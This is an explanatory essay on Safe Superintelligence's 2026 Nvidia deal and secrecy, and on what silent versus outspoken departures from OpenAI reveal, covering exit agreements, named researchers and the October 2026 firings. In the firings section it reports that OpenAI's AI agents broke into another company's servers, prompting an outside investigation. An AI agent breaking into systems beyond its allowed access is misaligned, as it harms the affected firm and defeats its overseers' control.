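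On 27 July 2026 Nvidia and SSI announced a long-term partnership. Nvidia would invest in SSI and give it access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest platform for AI computing, which would raise SSI's computing power by "an order of magnitude", or about ten times. The companies did not disclose the size of the investment, but a person briefed on the deal told Seetharaman of Reuters that it was $5 billion. Two people said the deal had come together within weeks. SSI plans to reach the tenfold increase within twelve months, according to it-daily's *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* (2026). SSI has not published how much computing power it is starting from, so the total it would reach is unknown.

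Reports disagree about how much SSI has raised in total. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives more than $7 billion, citing the data company PitchBook. FutureSearch adds up the three rounds and gets $8 billion, which matches the $3 billion Sutskever gave in November 2025 plus Nvidia's later $5 billion. The $32 billion valuation dates from April 2025, and nobody has reported a newer one.

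In the interview, Sutskever argued that SSI did not need the largest computers because other companies spend much of their money on running models for customers and on sales and product staff, which made the gap in research smaller than it looked. Patel answered that OpenAI was thought to spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever said that such companies split their computing power among many projects, and that SSI had enough to prove its ideas. By July 2026 he was saying that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". If he meant that the ideas had passed their early tests, the deal is consistent with what he told Patel, but he has not made any results public.

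The deal gives SSI years of funding without revenue and ties it more closely to a supplier. Globes expected SSI to repay Nvidia's investment by buying its processors. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) described a wider worry that Nvidia was using its cash to support its customers, which could spread financial trouble from one company to another. Such trouble could reach SSI even if it never sold a product.

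Globes also reported that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a launch, but named no source. The founders promised protection only from short-term pressure, and investors who paid for shares at a $32 billion valuation will want a return eventually. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said it was focusing on research for now and that the answer "will reveal itself".

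### The case against a secret lab

Anyone who thinks competition makes AI more dangerous has reason to worry about SSI. It is another well-funded company trying to build superintelligence, and if it succeeds, its rivals will try to catch up. Sutskever told Patel that a successful release would show other companies that something different was possible, and that they would try to figure out how the system worked, which the release itself would not reveal.

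The secrecy also means that people have to take SSI's good intentions on trust. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, remarked that little was known about the company beyond the $3 billion it had raised. Nvidia got what the two companies called "rare access" to SSI's research before investing. But Nvidia was deciding whether to put money into a customer, and neither company has said that Nvidia examined the safety work or published any findings.

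Sutskever briefly explained his secrecy to Patel, saying that not all ideas in machine learning "are discussed freely" any more and that circumstances made it hard to go into detail about his own. A reasonable argument for this secrecy is that if SSI has found a better way for machines to learn, publishing it would help every competitor, including careless ones. SSI also adds less to the rush to release products than a company with customers would, and it may be testing something new in an industry with, in Sutskever's words, "more companies than ideas".

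That is a good argument for keeping a learning method secret, but a much weaker one for withholding safety tests or the rules for stopping a project, because SSI could describe most of these without explaining how its models learn. Sutskever told Patel that it would help if companies had a short list of ideas for aligning powerful AI, and he welcomed a first small collaboration on safety between OpenAI and Anthropic. SSI has not published alignment ideas or safety work that other labs could use.

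## What a quiet exit into a new lab tells outsiders, compared with public criticism

Sutskever left OpenAI without criticising it and started a competitor that tells the public very little. Several colleagues who left around the same time said openly what they thought was wrong, and at least one of them expected to lose a large amount of money for doing so. How much outsiders can infer from Sutskever's silence depends on how often people who leave for other reasons also keep quiet, and on what OpenAI asked departing staff to sign.

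The usual terms for this come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Managers feel pressure when people leave but learn little about what is wrong. They learn more from complaints, but complaining takes effort, and managers can ignore or punish it. A believable threat to leave makes managers listen, yet if the people who care most leave first, the organisation loses its best critics. People can also combine exit and voice by resigning and saying why.

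Sutskever first tried to change OpenAI from within. He had far more power to do so than most employees because he could vote to dismiss the chief executive. Six months after that attempt failed, he left without publicly criticizing the company.

### What silence is worth as evidence

Suppose 200 researchers leave AI companies, 100 over safety and 100 for other reasons (these numbers are invented). An outsider who knows nothing else about one of them should put the chance of a safety motive at 50%. Of the 100 who left over safety, 70 say nothing and 30 criticise their employer in public. Of the other 100, 90 say nothing and 10 criticise. In total, 70 of the 160 silent leavers left over safety, so silence lowers the estimate to about 44%. Because 30 of the 40 critics left over safety, public criticism raises it to 75%.

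Silence shifts the estimate of whether someone left over safety much less than criticism does, because most people keep quiet whatever their reasons. Suppose all 200 departing employees sign a contract that forbids criticism, and all of them obey it. Half of them left over safety, so the estimate stays at 50% and outsiders learn nothing about motive from the silence.

Some acts are much stronger evidence of why someone left than a critical post is. Economists call an act a costly signal when it is informative because someone who did not mean it would have to give up too much to do it. Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with the example of education. A degree can show employers that a worker is able if less able workers would find it too hard to get. Suppose, again with an invented number, that people who leave over safety are 20 times as likely as others who leave to give up most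 of their savings to speak freely. Seeing someone do it would raise the estimated chance that they left over safety from 50% to about 95%, however rare the act is.

Nobody knows the real rates for AI researchers. The example also assumes that each person leaves for a single reason, but someone like Sutskever could have left over safety, a broken working relationship and a new idea all at once.

### The terms OpenAI asked leavers to sign

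On 17 May 2024, three days after Sutskever announced his departure, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned (Piper, quoted in Willison, 2024). For many people, this was worth millions of dollars.

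*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from soon afterwards, quotes the contract at more length. Employees promised to keep its terms confidential "now and forever" and accepted liability for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they broke it. The post estimates that more than 500 people may have signed. Because the signers could not mention the contract, outsiders could easily take their silence as a sign that they had no serious complaints.

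Altman apologised and, in posts quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he should have known about the provision but had not. On 23 May the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) gives the only stated exception, which covered cases where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee.

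OpenAI told some former staff by email that it was releasing them from the provision, but told others only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, got his release and then noticed that he still wasn't allowed to disclose that the provision had existed. He asked the company for permission and got it. Few others announced their release, which worried the people behind the forum post, but Piper replied that she had heard from many former employees and was confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the terms widely.

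### Whether the terms bound Sutskever

In the same reply, Piper wrote that the exception for mutual agreements "includes Sutskever and likely also Anthropic leadership". She had seen the exit documents and had better sources among former staff than anyone else writing about them. Her statement is therefore good evidence that Sutskever had promised not to criticise OpenAI and that the May release did not free him. But she did not say how she knew, and the agreement is not public, nor are its date, length or scope.

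A mutual promise would help explain why Altman's farewell message was as warm as Sutskever's. It would also make Sutskever's public silence nearly worthless as evidence about his motives, because he would have had to keep quiet whether he left over safety or not. His willingness to sign is perhaps a little more informative, since someone who felt an urgent need to warn the public would be less likely to agree. But with billions of dollars of equity at stake, many people with serious worries would have signed too.

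A private agreement generally can't stop a witness from answering truthfully under oath, so a contractual ban on criticism probably doesn't explain why Sutskever gave such a short answer about leaving in his deposition.

Even people free of such a contract often keep quiet. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and now runs METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, signed the exit agreement but doubted that it covered reasonable criticism. She thought researchers were held back more by confidentiality agreements, which cover anything they saw inside a company; by the labs' informal power to stop collaborating with critics or make life harder for their friends; and by a wish to be neutral experts instead of campaigners. All three could apply to someone who left over safety, so silence is weak evidence even without a contract.

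### Colleagues who spoke out

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it built AGI. In 2023 he had told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety", and by his account Altman agreed but little changed. When he left, OpenAI gave him 60 days to sign the exit agreement or lose his vested equity, and he refused to sign. TIME puts the equity at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

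This is the clearest costly signal among the departures, because he expected to lose his equity when he refused, although OpenAI later restored it. His refusal shows how much he valued being free to criticise the company, but not whether his criticism was correct. At first he was not sure what he wanted to say. The confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he was hired also still limited what he could say.

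Leike gave up less, as far as anyone can tell, but said more. In his thread of 17 May 2024, he wrote that he had been "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership" about the company's core priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also complained that his team was short of computing power, which journalists could check. It is unclear whether he had signed the exit agreement or what he risked by posting. Later that month he joined Anthropic to do similar work. Someone about to join a competitor has a small extra reason to criticise his old employer, but Leike knew about the shortage first-hand.

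Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team, told Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had fired him that spring after he sent the board a memo about poor security. According to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*, the official reason was a leak. Aschenbrenner had shared a document with outside researchers after removing what he considered confidential. He too refused to sign the exit papers, though signing would have let him keep nearly $1 million in equity. This is his account, and OpenAI had not answered it in detail when thezvi wrote.

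On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. They asked companies to make four commitments:

- to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish critics through their equity;
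- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body;
- to support open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The letter is weaker evidence about OpenAI than Leike's thread, because it asks for general rules and does not describe any particular danger. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explained that he had signed without having anything to warn about. Anyone hoping to learn what the signatories had seen would have been disappointed, and the newsletter Platformer headlined its commentary *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

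### The founders of Anthropic

Sutskever's path most resembles that of the group who left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. The group, which included Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, and his sister Daniela, said little in public at the time about their disagreements with the company. Like Sutskever, they gave up senior jobs at a leading lab and put their effort into a competitor. If Piper is right about the mutual agreements, they may also have promised not to criticise OpenAI.

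In November 2024, Amodei explained the choice to the podcaster Lex Fridman, saying that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. Sutskever's "big new vision" sounds much the same. The important difference is that Anthropic has since published safety research and released its models, which lets outsiders judge how it has acted on its founders' concerns, while SSI has done neither.

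Anthropic has also lost people who think it is part of the problem. Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic in search of more caution, then resigned in September 2026. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (The Brussels Times, *They're 'playing with our lives'*, 2026). He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

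Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public and kept their jobs. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. So people can sometimes criticise a lab without leaving it, if its managers tolerate it.

### The dismissals of October 2026

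In the autumn of 2026, how freely OpenAI employees could speak up became a public dispute. The company had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October, and the three published a letter a week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak.

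OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) covers both sides' accounts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into another firm's servers. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced AI monitorable, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

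Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the three shared and the text of the policies. OpenAI did not give details, and the researchers had their reputations to defend. Unlike Sutskever, they did not choose to leave, so their departure doesn't show whether they wanted to. But if staff now believe that talking to an outside evaluator can get them fired, more of those with safety concerns will keep quiet, and outsiders will learn even less from their silence.

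### What public criticism changed

Speaking out had its most concrete result of 2024 when OpenAI withdrew its exit terms six days after Piper's story. Kokotajlo's refusal drew attention to the terms, and Piper had the documents. Altman said the company had already been fixing the paperwork for about a month, so it might have changed the terms anyway, but a public apology and a mass release from them within a week look like a response to the publicity.

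An effect on safety work is much harder to find. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in the week of Leike's thread, and thezvi thought that Altman and Brockman's longer reply to Leike contained nothing new. Kokotajlo estimated in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August 2024. Noisy and quiet departures both contributed to the pattern Hirschman worried about, in which the people most likely to object are the first to leave.

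These few cases can't show whether noisy exits work better than quiet ones, because the circumstances differed too much. Sutskever was a co-founder with billions of dollars at stake, Kokotajlo was a researcher with about two million, and the Anthropic group left before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous. The departures may also have influenced one another. Thezvi thinks it highly plausible that Aschenbrenner's firing was a major reason why Leike and Sutskever left. The timing fits, but there is no direct evidence, and Sutskever has never mentioned it as a reason. Outsiders can also count only the complaints that people made public. Many others may have left over safety and said nothing, and nobody knows what would have happened if they had spoken.

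### The case for leaving quietly

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made the best-known argument for discretion when he objected to the June 2024 letter. He said that staff at the leading labs had always been free to discuss the dangers of AI in public, as long as they did not share confidential information, and that the letter would upset this "delicate and important trust equilibrium". He argued that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they expected the researchers to attack a launch afterwards. Achiam was writing about disclosures of confidential information, which a resignation letter need not contain. But the same worry applies to a lesser degree, since managers may be less open with safety staff who might leave and complain.

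Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that this had not been her experience. She said colleagues included her in discussions about launches, knowing she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her answer is less useful to safety researchers at companies whose managers don't want to hear objections, where they would most want to be included in such discussions.

Keeping quiet also lowers the legal risk for former employees, who can be sued and may not know which facts they are allowed to repeat. Leike showed that a former employee can say something useful about priorities and resources without revealing technical secrets. Silence is still fairly easy to defend when someone would have to describe a specific danger inside a lab, because the details that would make the warning convincing are often confidential.

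Amodei argues that founders should put their effort into building something better rather than spend years fighting former colleagues. They will also need investors, staff and suppliers, who may prefer not to join a feud. Founders can still say why they left, since a short explanation takes only an afternoon. Leike wrote one and was working at Anthropic within weeks.

### The case against leaving quietly

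Kokotajlo argued that there was almost no outside oversight of AI companies and that their researchers were among the few people able to warn the public. If they leave without explaining, voters, regulators and the colleagues who stay learn nothing about what went wrong. The open letter added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many risks from AI don't yet involve breaking any law. Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees without charge, made the same point in an article for CNN.

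A defender of quiet exit can answer that vague public warnings don't help regulators much either, and that a private conversation with a board or an official might do more. This is a fair point about the letter, which named no particular danger. But Sutskever had already tried going to the board, and he lost his seat as a result. He may have spoken privately to officials since, which could be a defence of him, but outsiders wouldn't know, and that is a problem for the case for quiet exit.

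The other objection, which applies to Anthropic as much as to SSI, is that a new lab gives its rivals another reason to hurry. Coxon spoke of an "excessive paranoia of OpenAI" that can help people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more carefully, and five years later one of their researchers resigned over the race between the two companies.

The founders' best reply is that the race would have gone on without them, and that it is better to have a careful company near the front, where it can study the most powerful models and show others good practice. Nobody can check the first claim, because we can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had never existed. The second depends on outsiders being able to see and copy that practice, which they can do to some extent at Anthropic but not yet at SSI.
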